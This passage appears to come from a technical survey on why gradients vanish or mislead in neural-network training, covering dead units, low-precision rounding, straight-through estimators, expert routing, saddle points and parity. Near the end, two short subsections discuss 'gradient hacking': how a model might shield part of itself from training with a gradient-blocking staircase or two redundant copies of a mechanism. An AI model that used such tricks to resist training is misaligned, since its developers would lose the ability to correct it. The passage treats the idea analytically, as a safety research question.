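Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found similar problems in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), which studies how networks become less able to learn new things over a long series of tasks. In one experiment, each task was to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, or worse. In another, the researchers shuffled the pixels of MNIST digits in a new way for each of 800 tasks. Up to 25% of units died with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, and about 60% with Adam.

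Dohare and colleagues say that a first-layer unit that dies in the MNIST experiment stays dead forever, because the pixel values always lie between 0 and 1. This is true of a unit like the one with b = −10, which no image can activate. But a unit that is inactive only on the current task's images could in principle become active when the pixels are shuffled again. The researchers also found that L2 regularisation, which with SGD amounts to weight decay, reduced the loss of plasticity. The share of dead units still kept rising, as one would expect if decay shrinks a unit's weights without changing the sign of its pre-activation.

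Dead units explain only part of the loss of plasticity. In experiments with many activation functions, *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) found that settings with fewer than about 8% dead units reached 27–33% accuracy, while those with more than 25% reached 20% or less. The correlation between dead units and accuracy was −0.51, so dead units account for about a quarter of the variation. Gradient size predicted accuracy much less well, with a correlation of −0.11, possibly because the gradient can also be small when the network has already learned the task.

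Growing weights can also cause flat regions. In networks whose output stays the same when all the weights grow in proportion, doubling the weights halves the gradient. *SingularClip* (2026) describes how this shrinking gradient can eventually stall learning, even if every unit is still active.

Counts of dead units also depend on the data used to check them. Dohare and colleagues gradually added classes to an image-recognition task, CIFAR-100, and found that more and more units were active less than 1% of the time. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) used a similar task and found that the number of dead neurons fell. It attributes this partly to the growing test set, which was more likely to contain an image that activated any given neuron. The same problem arises in training sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's activity into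 many features. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) checks for dead features over 10,000 training steps, or at least ten million tokens (words or parts of words), because rare features often look dead in a single batch.

Loss of plasticity may also depend on how abruptly the tasks change. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) finds that the loss is less of a problem when one task blends into the next. But when Dohare and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden units on a slowly changing problem, the networks' error still rose to the level of a linear model.

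Units can die in large numbers in language models too. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with ReLU and a mild penalty on activations, to make fewer neurons active and the model faster. More than 30% of the feed-forward neurons became permanently inactive, most of them within about the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps. Weight decay throughout training did not prevent this. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% without the penalty, so the model evidently didn't need those neurons at this scale. Many current language models use smoother activation functions, which have nearly flat regions but few exactly flat ones.

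### Gradients and updates that round to zero

A nonzero gradient can become zero when the computer stores it. In FP16, a 16-bit format, values smaller than 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) become zero. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) found in *Mixed Precision Training* that an object detector failed to train in FP16 for this reason. They fixed this by multiplying the loss by 8 before backpropagation, which multiplies every gradient by 8, and then dividing the gradients by 8 before updating the weights. The detector then matched its accuracy in 32-bit training.

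Some networks need much more loss scaling. In a demonstration in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in the first layer rounded to zero in FP16. When the loss was scaled by 65,536, more than a third of them were still zero, and only at a factor of 2²⁸ were they all nonzero.

BF16, another 16-bit format, covers the same range as 32-bit numbers, so small gradients don't round to zero. But it stores fewer digits, so a small update can be lost to rounding when added to a much larger weight. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. An update of 0.000003 is too small to change the weight, and without a more precise copy of the weight, a million such updates would leave it unchanged. If the optimiser keeps a 32-bit copy, the updates accumulate there, and about 20 in the same direction are enough to change the BF16 weight.

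In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied five language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of parameters had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the BF16 weights did not change. Over a whole run, many of the small updates accumulate in the 32-bit copy of the weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared models before and after training and found that 36–92% of BF16 weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, versus 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

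Without the 32-bit copy, the lost updates can ruin training. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) reports fine-tuning two robot-control models, SmolVLA and π0.5, on simulated object-handling tasks. When most of the trainable weights were in BF16 with no 32-bit copy, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to those weights at every check. Rounding also erased weight decay in these runs.

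| Model | Learning rate | Success without 32-bit copy | Success with 32-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.0001 (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.00001 | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| π0.5 | 0.000025 (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| π0.5 | 0.0000025 | 5.1% | 80.9% |

A lower learning rate normally makes first-order predictions more accurate, but here it did much more damage, because more updates fell below the rounding threshold. The training loss was a poor indicator of the problem, since it fell even in the runs that ended with success rates near 5%. The gap at SmolVLA's default learning rate is less certain, because it shrank to 4.2 points when the robot re-planned its movements more often.

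Developers now also train language models mostly in 4-bit formats, which turn more gradients into exact zeros. By the end of pretraining, 7% of the parameters in NVIDIA's language model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) had zero weight gradients. In a comparison on a smaller model, 4-bit training produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 after the same amount of data. Switching back to BF16 returned the count to normal, so the parameters were not permanently stuck. Many of the lost gradients were probably below 10⁻¹², and Adam would have turned those into very small steps anyway.

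Stochastic rounding reduces the damage by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. A value a tenth of the way from 0 to the next representable number becomes that number one time in ten, and 0 otherwise. In *FP4 All the Way*, Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues (2025) used it for gradients when training a 7-billion-parameter model in 4-bit precision on up to 200 billion tokens. The model did about as well on standard tasks as one trained in BF16.

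The random rounding adds noise to the gradient. If the noise has variance σ² for each parameter, the expected change in the loss becomes

−η‖g‖² + (η²/2)(gᵀHg + σ² tr(H))

where tr(H) is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. This is the earlier second-order formula with a term for the noise. As the gradient shrinks, the first two terms shrink with it, but the noise term does not. Under simplifying assumptions, Chmiel and colleagues calculate that training stops being effective when the typical gradient per parameter falls below about √3 times σ. In a test on a 60-million-parameter model, switching to more precise gradients near this point closed the gap with full-precision training.

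*What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that 4-bit pretraining slows the learning of rare facts, a drawback that may not show up in scores on standard tasks.

### What moves a parameter off a flat region

A dead unit's own gradient can't revive it, but changes elsewhere in the network can, for example when an earlier layer raises x. A penalty can also link a dead unit to active ones. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) penalises a layer when its units' weight vectors are not at right angles to each other. As active units learn and their weights turn, the penalty turns the dead units' weights too, which may make some active again, though the paper offers no guarantee of this.

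New data can have the same effect. A unit that is inactive on every current training example may be active on an example from a new task, and it then receives a gradient even though its weights haven't changed. This also applies to a unit designed to switch itself off.

Random noise can revive a unit, but small noise alone takes a long time. If each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the bias of −10, the bias needs on the order of 80 million steps to drift up by 9. Weight decay makes the noise far more effective. If decay multiplies the bias by 0.999 at each step, then after 7,000 steps the original bias has shrunk to about −0.009, while the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of about 0.022. The unit then has a fair chance of being active, although neither decay nor noise alone would have revived it in that time. Dohare and colleagues tested a method called Shrink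 and Perturb, which combines the two. With the right amount of noise, it almost eliminated the loss of plasticity on the shuffled MNIST tasks, but too little noise had no effect and too much made the problem worse.

Resets are more direct. Sokar and colleagues gave dormant neurons new random incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to zero. The zeros keep the network's output almost unchanged at first, and the outgoing weights can start to move at the next step, as in the example with a and u. Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which does the same to a few of the least-used units at a time. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, it replaced about one unit in the 512-unit last layer every 200 updates. The network had almost no dead units and did not lose plasticity.

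Cetin and colleagues used a gentler reset in their language model. After every step, they shrank each dead neuron's incoming gate weights by a tenth and added a little random noise. This almost eliminated dead neurons. Average accuracy was 46.6%, compared with 46.2% without the resets.

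## Thresholds, routing and rounding inside a model

Some components have a zero gradient almost everywhere because their output is constant between jumps. A hard threshold outputs 1 if its input exceeds some value and 0 otherwise. Argmax, which picks the position of the largest number in a list, jumps when another number becomes the largest. Quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, jumps halfway between neighbouring values. A dead ReLU unit, by contrast, has a zero gradient only while its inputs and weights stay in a certain range.

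Language models can contain two more such components. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called the router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A slight change in the router's scores can switch the token to a different expert. When a language model writes text, it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. For a given random draw, a slight change in the probabilities usually leaves the token the same but occasionally replaces it.

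A step function has no derivative at its jumps. Everywhere else its derivative is zero, and automatic differentiation correctly returns zero. But averaging these derivatives over many inputs gives the wrong slope for the average loss.

### The missing boundary term

Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a component outputs 1 when x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. Its average output is the share of values above θ, which is 1 − θ, so the slope of the average with respect to θ is −1. Automatic differentiation computes a slope for each sampled x and averages the results. A tiny change to θ leaves the output for each sampled x unchanged, so every slope is 0, and the average is 0 however many samples there are.

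Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.51 drops the output from 1 to 0 for 1% of samples and leaves the rest unchanged, so the average falls by 0.01. A smaller increase switches fewer samples, but each one's output still drops by 1, so the rate of change stays at −1. The software misses this contribution, called the boundary term, which equals the size of the jump times the density of samples at the jump, here −1 × 1. A kink has no boundary term because the output doesn't jump when a sample crosses it.

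Michel, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributions for Compositionally Differentiating Parametric Discontinuities*, tested how omitting the boundary terms affects training. They fitted a bell curve that was cut off at two points to a complete bell curve. The cut-offs started at −1 and 4, and their best values were −10 and 10, the ends of the range. With standard automatic differentiation, the centre of the curve moved, but the cut-offs did not because their gradients were zero. When the researchers added samples at the cut-offs to compute the boundary terms, both cut-offs reached their best values, and the final loss was more than a thousand times lower.

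The same problem arises in computer graphics, where an object's edge makes the brightness of a point jump. An experiment in *Constant-Memory Differentiable Light Tracing* (2026) used gradients to recover a bar's position from its shadow. Without the boundary term, the gradient was zero and the bar stayed where it was. With it, the bar returned to within 0.0001 units of its true position in about 40 steps. Another solution is to remove the jump, as *Real Cameras are Radiometric* (2026) does by slightly blurring the edges of a printed pattern.

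A missing boundary term is harder to notice when the rest of the gradient isn't zero. Sornwanee (2026), in *Differentiable Integer Programming is not Differentiable*, gives an example in which the output is p with probability p and 0 otherwise. The average output is p², with slope 2p, but the slopes of the individual samples average only p. Sornwanee shows that a published method for optimising over whole numbers makes this kind of mistake. In a one-dimensional example, the method descends a different function from the one its designers intended. That function happens to lead to the right answer, whereas the intended one can have its minimum in the wrong place. In two dimensions, the method may not descend any function.

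### The straight-through estimator

Developers who want to train through a jump usually replace the zero derivative with a more useful one. The straight-through estimator keeps the original function in the forward pass and uses a substitute derivative, most simply 1, in the backward pass.

*PARQ* (2025) describes training with quantised weights. The developer keeps a full-precision weight w, often called the latent weight, and the model computes with its rounded version q(w). Backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to q(w), and the optimiser uses it to update w as if it were the derivative with respect to w.

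*Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* (Wenshøj, Pepin and Selvan, 2025) illustrates the effect of the straight-through estimator with a one-weight model. The model outputs q(w), which is w rounded to the nearest whole number. With a target of 0.75, the loss is ½(q(w) − 0.75)². Its true derivative with respect to w is zero except at the jumps, so plain gradient descent would never move w. The straight-through derivative is q(w) − 0.75. This is −0.75 when w is just below 0.5, so w rises, and 0.25 when w is just above 0.5, so w falls.

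With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.46 moves to 0.535 and then cycles through 0.51, 0.485, 0.56 and 0.535 forever. The model outputs 1 on three of every four steps and 0 on the other, so its average output is exactly the target of 0.75. But the model uses only one rounded weight at a time, and whenever that rounded weight drops to 0, the loss rises from about 0.03 to 0.28. A smaller learning rate makes w move less, but q(w) still jumps by 1.

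In this example the straight-through update is the slope of a V-shaped function with its minimum at w = 0.5, which is a different function from the model's loss. With several weights, there may be no such function. Suppose the loss is q(u)q(v). The straight-through derivatives are q(v) for u and q(u) for v. Now move (u, v) around a rectangle, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1.2), then to (0, 1.2) and back. Adding up derivative times distance gives

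0 + 1.2 − 1 + 0 = 0.2

Integrating a gradient around a closed loop gives zero. The straight-through update can give a nonzero result, so it lacks the path property that makes backpropagation reliable at kinks. In *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, Gygax and Zenke (2024) find that the substitute derivatives used in networks of hard-threshold units are also generally not the gradient of any loss.

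Gygax and Zenke also consider an exception, a single unit that switches on at random with a probability that rises smoothly with its input. If the substitute derivative is the slope of that probability, it is the exact derivative of the unit's average output, though this doesn't extend to networks with several layers. Ying (2026) analyses another exception in *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks*, a two-layer network of hard-threshold units with fixed output weights. If the first-layer weights start at zero and the outputs are large enough, straight-through training exactly follows a subgradient of a convex loss, though not of the network's own loss.

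A straight-through estimator can also approximate the missing boundary term. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) uses one to train sparse autoencoders in which each feature has an adjustable threshold. Inputs above the threshold pass through unchanged, and those below it become zero. The substitute derivative is nonzero only within a narrow window around the threshold, and it grows as the window narrows. In the example with x and θ, a window 0.1 wide contains about 100 of 1,000 samples. Each contributes −1/0.1 = −10, so the average over all 1,000 is about −1, the correct slope.

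Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove that their update for the thresholds is a standard statistical estimate of the gradient of the average loss. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few samples fall inside it, and biased if the window is too wide, because it includes samples too far from the jump. The other weights also affect how many features are active, but they receive no gradient from the penalty on that number, so the update for the whole network is not the gradient of its average loss.

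### Weights that keep flipping

Real networks show the same oscillation as the one-weight example. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillation-Reduced MXFP4 Training for Vision Transformers*, trained image classifiers in a 4-bit format. As the learning rate approached zero at the end of training, the full-precision weights almost stopped changing, but the quantised weights kept changing by large amounts. Some latent weights hovered around −0.75, the midpoint between the permitted values −1 and −0.5, so a tiny update could flip them from one value to the other.

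The smallest model classified 63.73% of images correctly in full precision and 59.75% in 4 bits. Chen and colleagues blame the gap mainly on flipping weights. Their methods for reducing flips improved accuracy and, combined with other changes to 4-bit training, cut the loss of accuracy by more than half compared with a baseline method. But flips can't be the whole explanation, because quantising only the activations, with the weights left in full precision, lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. Quantising only the weights lowered it by about 1 point.

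Yang and Aamodt (2026), in *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution*, found oscillation in language models of up to 610 million parameters, with weights and activations of 2 bits or fewer. The oscillation persisted across quantisers, optimisers and substitute derivatives. After each step, they adjusted the latent weights so that their histogram matched a bell curve centred on zero, which breaks up the clusters at rounding boundaries. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.5 points on average and up to 21, and made training take about 4% longer. The adjustment also changes weights far from any boundary, so some of the improvement may come from something other than breaking up the clusters.

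Wenshøj and colleagues argue that oscillation can be useful. They split the straight-through derivative in their example into two parts:

q(w) − 0.75 = (w − 0.75) − (w − q(w))

The first part is the ordinary gradient without rounding. The second pushes w away from the nearest permitted value and towards the boundary. Two image classifiers trained in full precision, with only a penalty that imitates this push, tolerated later rounding to 3 or more bits about as well as networks trained with quantisation. The push may make a network learn to work whichever way its weights round. This is compatible with Yang and Aamodt's results because they used fewer bits, which puts the permitted values further apart and makes each flip more disruptive.

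### Smooth relaxations

A relaxation replaces the jump with a smooth rise in both the forward and the backward pass. In the threshold example, the output becomes the sigmoid of (x − θ)/τ, where τ, called the temperature, sets how gradual the rise is. Backpropagation then computes the true gradient of the relaxed loss. How well this matches the original loss depends on τ. At θ = 0.5, where the true slope is −1, the calculation gives:

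| Temperature τ | Average estimated slope | Standard deviation of a one-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.00 | 3.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | −0.46 | 0.03 |

At a low temperature the average is right, but the variance is high because most samples contribute almost nothing and the few near θ contribute a lot. Raising the temperature reduces the variance but makes the average wrong.

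Gumbel-softmax applies this idea to random choices, such as sampling a token. One way to sample from a list of probabilities is to take the logarithm of each, add noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and pick the option with the largest total. Gumbel-softmax divides the totals by τ and applies a softmax instead of picking the largest. The result is a blend of the options, such as 97% of one and 3% of another, which varies smoothly with the probabilities.

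A blend may not make sense in the system being modeled. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that blending in a chemical simulation means carrying out fractions of several reactions at once, although molecules come in whole numbers. Small errors can also build up. In a test in *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025), estimates at a temperature of 1 agreed closely with each other, but their average drifted further from the true gradient the longer the simulation ran.

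Developers often avoid blends by again using a straight-through estimator, which makes a real choice in the forward pass and uses the derivative of the blend in the backward pass. *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) explains that this estimator is biased in general, because the backward pass differentiates a calculation that the forward pass never performed. According to an analysis in *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), the bias doesn't vanish even when the model is nearly certain of its choice.

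### Score-function estimators

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE or the policy gradient, multiplies the loss that followed a choice by the derivative of the logarithm of that choice's probability. This avoids differentiating through the choice itself, which jumps, and works because the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights.

Suppose a model picks option A with probability p and option B otherwise, and the losses are 10 for A and 11 for B. The average loss is 10p + 11(1 − p), so its slope is −1. When the model picks A, the estimator returns 10/p, and when it picks B, it returns −11/(1 − p). At p = 0.5 these are 20 and −22, which average to −1. The estimator is unbiased, but every estimate is far from the true slope and half have the wrong sign.

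Subtracting a fixed number from both losses leaves the average estimate unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise. In this example, subtracting 10.5 makes both estimates exactly −1. GRPO compares each answer with its group's average for the same reason.

In its basic form, the score-function estimator gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the average loss, which neither of the other substitutes does in general. It can also handle a hard threshold if the developer adds random noise to the threshold's parameter, but it then estimates the gradient of the loss averaged over that noise. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) shows that for a step function with such noise, differentiating each sample still gives the wrong slope, while the score-function estimator is correct on average. Because the score-function estimator tends to be very noisy, *Does "Do Differentiable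 Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) uses a test to switch between estimators, avoiding ordinary derivatives only near jumps.

### Experts that receive no tokens

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the router gives each expert a score for each token. Under top-k routing, only the k experts with the highest scores run, and the layer sums their outputs, weighted by score. An expert that a token doesn't reach gets exactly zero gradient from that token through the layer. If no token reaches an expert, the loss on the data doesn't train it.

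The router learns only from the experts that ran. As *VER* (2025) explains, it can compare their outputs and raise the score of whichever expert would reduce the loss. The score of an expert that didn't run gets at most a weak, indirect update, which doesn't depend on what that expert would have produced. An expert can therefore stay unused even if using it would lower the loss. The chosen experts also improve with training, which makes the router more likely to choose them again.

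Softmax routing makes a neglected expert slow to recover even when every expert still contributes a little. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) analyses how a router's probabilities change under gradient descent with very small steps. If there are two experts and the neglected one has a steady advantage, its small probability p grows at a rate proportional to p². One factor of p comes from the gradient of its score, and the other from converting a change in score into a change in probability. The recovery time is then proportional to 1/p, so an expert that starts at 0.1% takes about ten times as long to recover as one that starts at 1%. The gradient points in the right direction throughout, but it is a poor guide to when the expert will recover.

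The usual remedy for neglected experts is an extra loss that penalises uneven use, which can raise an expert's score without any evidence that the expert is good. How training starts also matters. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) reports that many experts often remain permanently unused when training starts with more than one expert per token. But a model in the same paper with 256 experts per layer had no dead experts after starting with two per token and later switching to four.

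Trying another expert is a more direct way to find out whether it would do better. For tokens that a model predicts badly, *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) samples alternative sets of experts, compares their losses, and trains only the last layer's router to prefer the better ones. The comparison measures the jump in loss from switching experts, which no derivative along the current route captures.

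Routing also makes it hard to predict which parameters an update will change. In reinforcement learning, developers often use one program to generate answers and another to train on them. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how small numerical differences between the two programs, or a few updates made between generation and training, can send the same token to different experts. It also shows that two routes can produce identical token probabilities while training different experts, so comparing probabilities doesn't always reveal the mismatch.

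While training a 30-billion-parameter model, Jin and colleagues filtered out the roughly 8% of answers with the largest routing mismatch. When generation and training ran in parallel, so that answers often came from an older version of the model, filtering raised average peak accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems by 5.5 points. When the answers came from the current version and each batch produced a single update, accuracy with filtering fell from 80.0% to 78.5% on one set and rose from 71.3% to 72.4% on the other. Filtering seems to help mainly when the answers are out of date.

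### Staircases and stop-gradients

A stop-gradient is an instruction in the training code that passes a number forward unchanged but returns a derivative of zero. Developers use it to keep part of a calculation from learning. It also offers a simple way to write the straight-through estimator:

w + stop(q(w) − w)

In the forward pass the two copies of w cancel and leave q(w). In the backward pass the bracket contributes nothing, so the derivative is 1.

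A staircase function can block the gradient without any special instruction. If it rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 0.001, its output is off by at most 0.0005, but its derivative is zero between jumps. Smaller steps bring the output arbitrarily close to the input, but the derivative between jumps remains zero. Parameters that affect the loss only through the staircase therefore get no gradient, while those after it still learn. *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, a forum post that considers whether a model could protect itself this way, doubts that a staircase would be easy to learn or remain stable. The post also mentions the Cantor function, which rises continuously from 0 to 1 even though its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

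A sampled token blocks backpropagation in the same way when a language model takes it back as input. Reinforcement learning can still train the calculation that chose the token, because the score-function estimator uses the token's probability and needs no derivative through the token.

A network built only from ReLU units and weighted sums has a continuous output, so it can only approximate a staircase, using flat steps joined by steep ramps. Suppose the steps are 0.01 high and repeat every 0.01, with ramps 0.0001 wide. If the inputs are spread evenly, 99% land on a flat part, where the slope is zero, and 1% land on a ramp, where the slope is 100. The average slope is 1, the same as without the staircase, so over many examples the learning signal still gets through, in rare but large gradients.

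## Parameters that matter only in combination

In the earlier example with a and u, each parameter had a zero gradient while the other was zero. A closely related model shows how two parameters can matter only in combination. It outputs ab, with a target of 1 and the loss

L = ½(1 − ab)²

The loss is 0.5 when a and b are both 0. Raising either one alone to 1 leaves the loss at 0.5, but raising both to 1 reduces it to 0. Someone who tested the parameters one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

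The mixed second derivative, ∂²L/∂a∂b, measures this kind of interaction as the rate at which the slope for a changes as b changes. At a = b = 0 it is −1, so raising b by 0.1 changes the slope for a from 0 to −0.1, and gradient descent then raises a. Mixed derivatives are the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. The diagonal entries, which give the curvature for each parameter alone, are both zero at this point.

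For small changes s in a and t in b from the origin, the loss is about ½ − st. It falls if s and t have the same sign and rises if they have opposite signs. Since the gradient at the origin is zero, the origin is a saddle point.

### Waiting near a saddle point

Suppose training starts close to the origin, at a = b = 0.001, with a learning rate of 0.01. Each slope is about −0.001, so the first step raises each parameter by 0.00001, or 1%. Each parameter's slope steepens as the other parameter grows, so both keep growing by about 1% per step.

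| Step | a and b | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.5000 |
| 300 | 0.020 | 0.4996 |
| 510 | 0.16 | 0.475 |
| 650 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 755 | 0.88 | 0.025 |

By step 300 the parameters are 20 times their original size, but the loss has fallen by less than 0.1%. The loss takes about 755 steps to reach 0.025, and most of the fall comes in the last 250. First-order reasoning correctly predicts that the first step will lower the loss by about 0.00000002, but at that rate the loss would take about 24 million steps to reach 0.025.

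*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves this example exactly. The paper covers linear networks, which have layers of weights but no activation functions. For each pattern in the data, a and b are the strengths of the weights into and out of the hidden layer, and the target is the strength of the pattern, s. The product ab follows an S-shaped curve, and the time it takes to approach s is roughly proportional to 1/s. The starting size matters much less because the time depends on it only logarithmically. Starting from 0.0001 instead of 0.001 adds about 230 steps.

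Adding a third factor makes the wait far longer. If the model outputs abc and all three parameters start at 0.001, the slope of the loss in each parameter is only about a millionth, and the loss stays nearly flat for about 100,000 steps. Starting from 0.0001 increases this to about a million steps. The Hessian at the origin is now entirely zero, so the second-order approximation there also predicts no change in the loss.

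*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) proves that networks with smooth activations follow the same law. If the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the rest with weights of ordinary size, the time to leave the saddle grows like log(1/ε) when r is 2 and like 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. Adding layers with ordinary-sized weights changes the time only by a constant factor. For each r from 1 to 6, Rawal and DeWeese fitted the constant at one starting size, and the law closely predicted the escape times at the others. The proof assumes very small steps and a target that correlates with the individual inputs.

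Some starting points near a saddle lead towards it. From a = 0.001 and b = −0.001, for example, both parameters shrink towards zero. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) shows that such starting points form only a thin band, so a small random change to the parameters almost always moves them out of it. With such changes, gradient descent gets past saddles with little extra computation, provided that each has a direction of negative curvature, which the origin in the abc example lacks. Without them, delays can compound when training passes many saddles in turn. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs losses on which plain gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even from natural random starting points.

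Minibatch noise is a poor substitute for random changes to the parameters. In the ab model, the slope for a on any single example is b times some number, so the noise in that slope is also multiplied by b and vanishes at the saddle. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that this noise did not fundamentally change how linear networks move from saddle to saddle. In a six-layer network, patterns took longer to learn with SGD than with full-batch gradient descent.

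### Learning in stages

When the data contain several patterns, a linear network learns the strongest first. With the same starting values and learning rate as before, it takes about 690 steps to half-learn a pattern of strength 1 and about 3,050 to half-learn one of strength 0.2. The loss falls in a staircase, and each plateau is a saddle where the network has learned the stronger patterns but not the weaker ones. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that the time spent at each saddle grows with the logarithm of 1/ρ, where ρ is the initial scale of the weights, while the time to move to the next saddle does not depend on ρ. A network with a single layer of weights does not multiply weights together, and *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) finds that it learns each pattern by a simple exponential approach, without a plateau.

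Networks with activation functions can behave similarly. Saxe and colleagues trained one on 32 inputs whose features had a tree-like structure, and its learning curves stayed close to those of the linear theory, though the researchers warn that this match probably depends on the problem. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes two-layer networks that start with small weights. During each plateau, when the loss barely changes, neurons with tiny weights slowly turn towards useful directions. Then one grows quickly, and the loss drops. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses a case in which both neurons turn to the same direction, grow together until they reach a saddle, and later separate. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model of attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different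 tokens.

However, not all networks learn in stages. Rawal and DeWeese show that a deep network with a single output leaves its first saddle only once, with all the features of the target growing together in fixed proportions. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) states that proving deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training is an open problem.

### Parity

Parity functions are an extreme case of inputs that matter only in combination. Each of n inputs is 1 or −1, and the target is the product of k of them, but the learner is not told which k. Flipping any one of the k inputs flips the target, yet any k − 1 of them give no information about the target. No single input correlates with the target when k is at least 2, so Rawal and DeWeese's escape law does not apply.

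In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained a variety of networks on parities of k out of n inputs, with k small. The networks learned them abruptly, after a number of steps that grew roughly as a power of n, with the exponent proportional to k. Trying every set of k inputs would take about as long, but Barak and colleagues show that SGD makes steady progress rather than searching at random. The weights on the relevant inputs grow throughout the plateau, while the loss and the error rate hardly change.

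A small example shows how the gradient can single out the relevant inputs. Suppose there are five inputs and the target is x₁x₂. A ReLU unit starts with all five incoming weights at 1 and a small positive outgoing weight v. Averaged over all 32 combinations of input values, gradient descent initially raises the weights on x₁ and x₂ at a rate of about 0.19v and lowers the other three at about 0.06v. This happens because multiplying the target by x₁ leaves just x₂, while multiplying it by x₃ gives a product of three inputs, and whether the unit is active correlates more strongly with a single input than with a product of three. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026), which builds on their work, describes gradient descent as using this gap to gradually amplify the relevant inputs.

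The number of training steps needed rises steeply with k. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need on the order of n^(k−1) steps, which researchers have proved under specific assumptions. With n = 1,000 inputs, that is about a million steps for k = 3 and a thousand for k = 2. Revealing one of the three relevant bits in the training data reduces the k = 3 problem to the k = 2 problem.

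Learning the parity of an unknown set of k out of n input bits becomes intractable for gradient descent if k can be as large as n. Kearns proved in the 1990s that no efficient algorithm can learn every parity function if it uses only approximate averages over the data, and gradient descent on the full data uses only such averages. Yet networks can represent parity easily, and simple algebra can find the relevant bits from slightly more than n error-free examples.

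Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that poor local minima need not be the reason gradient descent fails. They study tree tensor networks, which combine inputs through a tree of multiplications and can represent parity. They prove that, for any target such a network can represent, every local minimum is a global minimum, as long as the weights are the smallest that produce the same outputs. If the weights start out this way, training keeps them this way when the steps are small enough.

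Saddles can cause the difficulty instead. Furman and colleagues show that moving a small distance r away from a "halfway" solution for the parity of all n inputs can lower the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). With 32 inputs, the exponent is 17, so although a path to lower loss exists, it can't be detected from derivatives of order 16 or below.

### Two copies of one mechanism

The comments on *Obstacles to gradient hacking* include a proposal for how part of a model could escape change during training, which also relies on interactions between parameters. Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism that training would otherwise remove, and either copy alone produces the full effect. Changing a weight in one copy makes no difference because the other copy still works, so the gradient for every weight in both copies should be close to zero.

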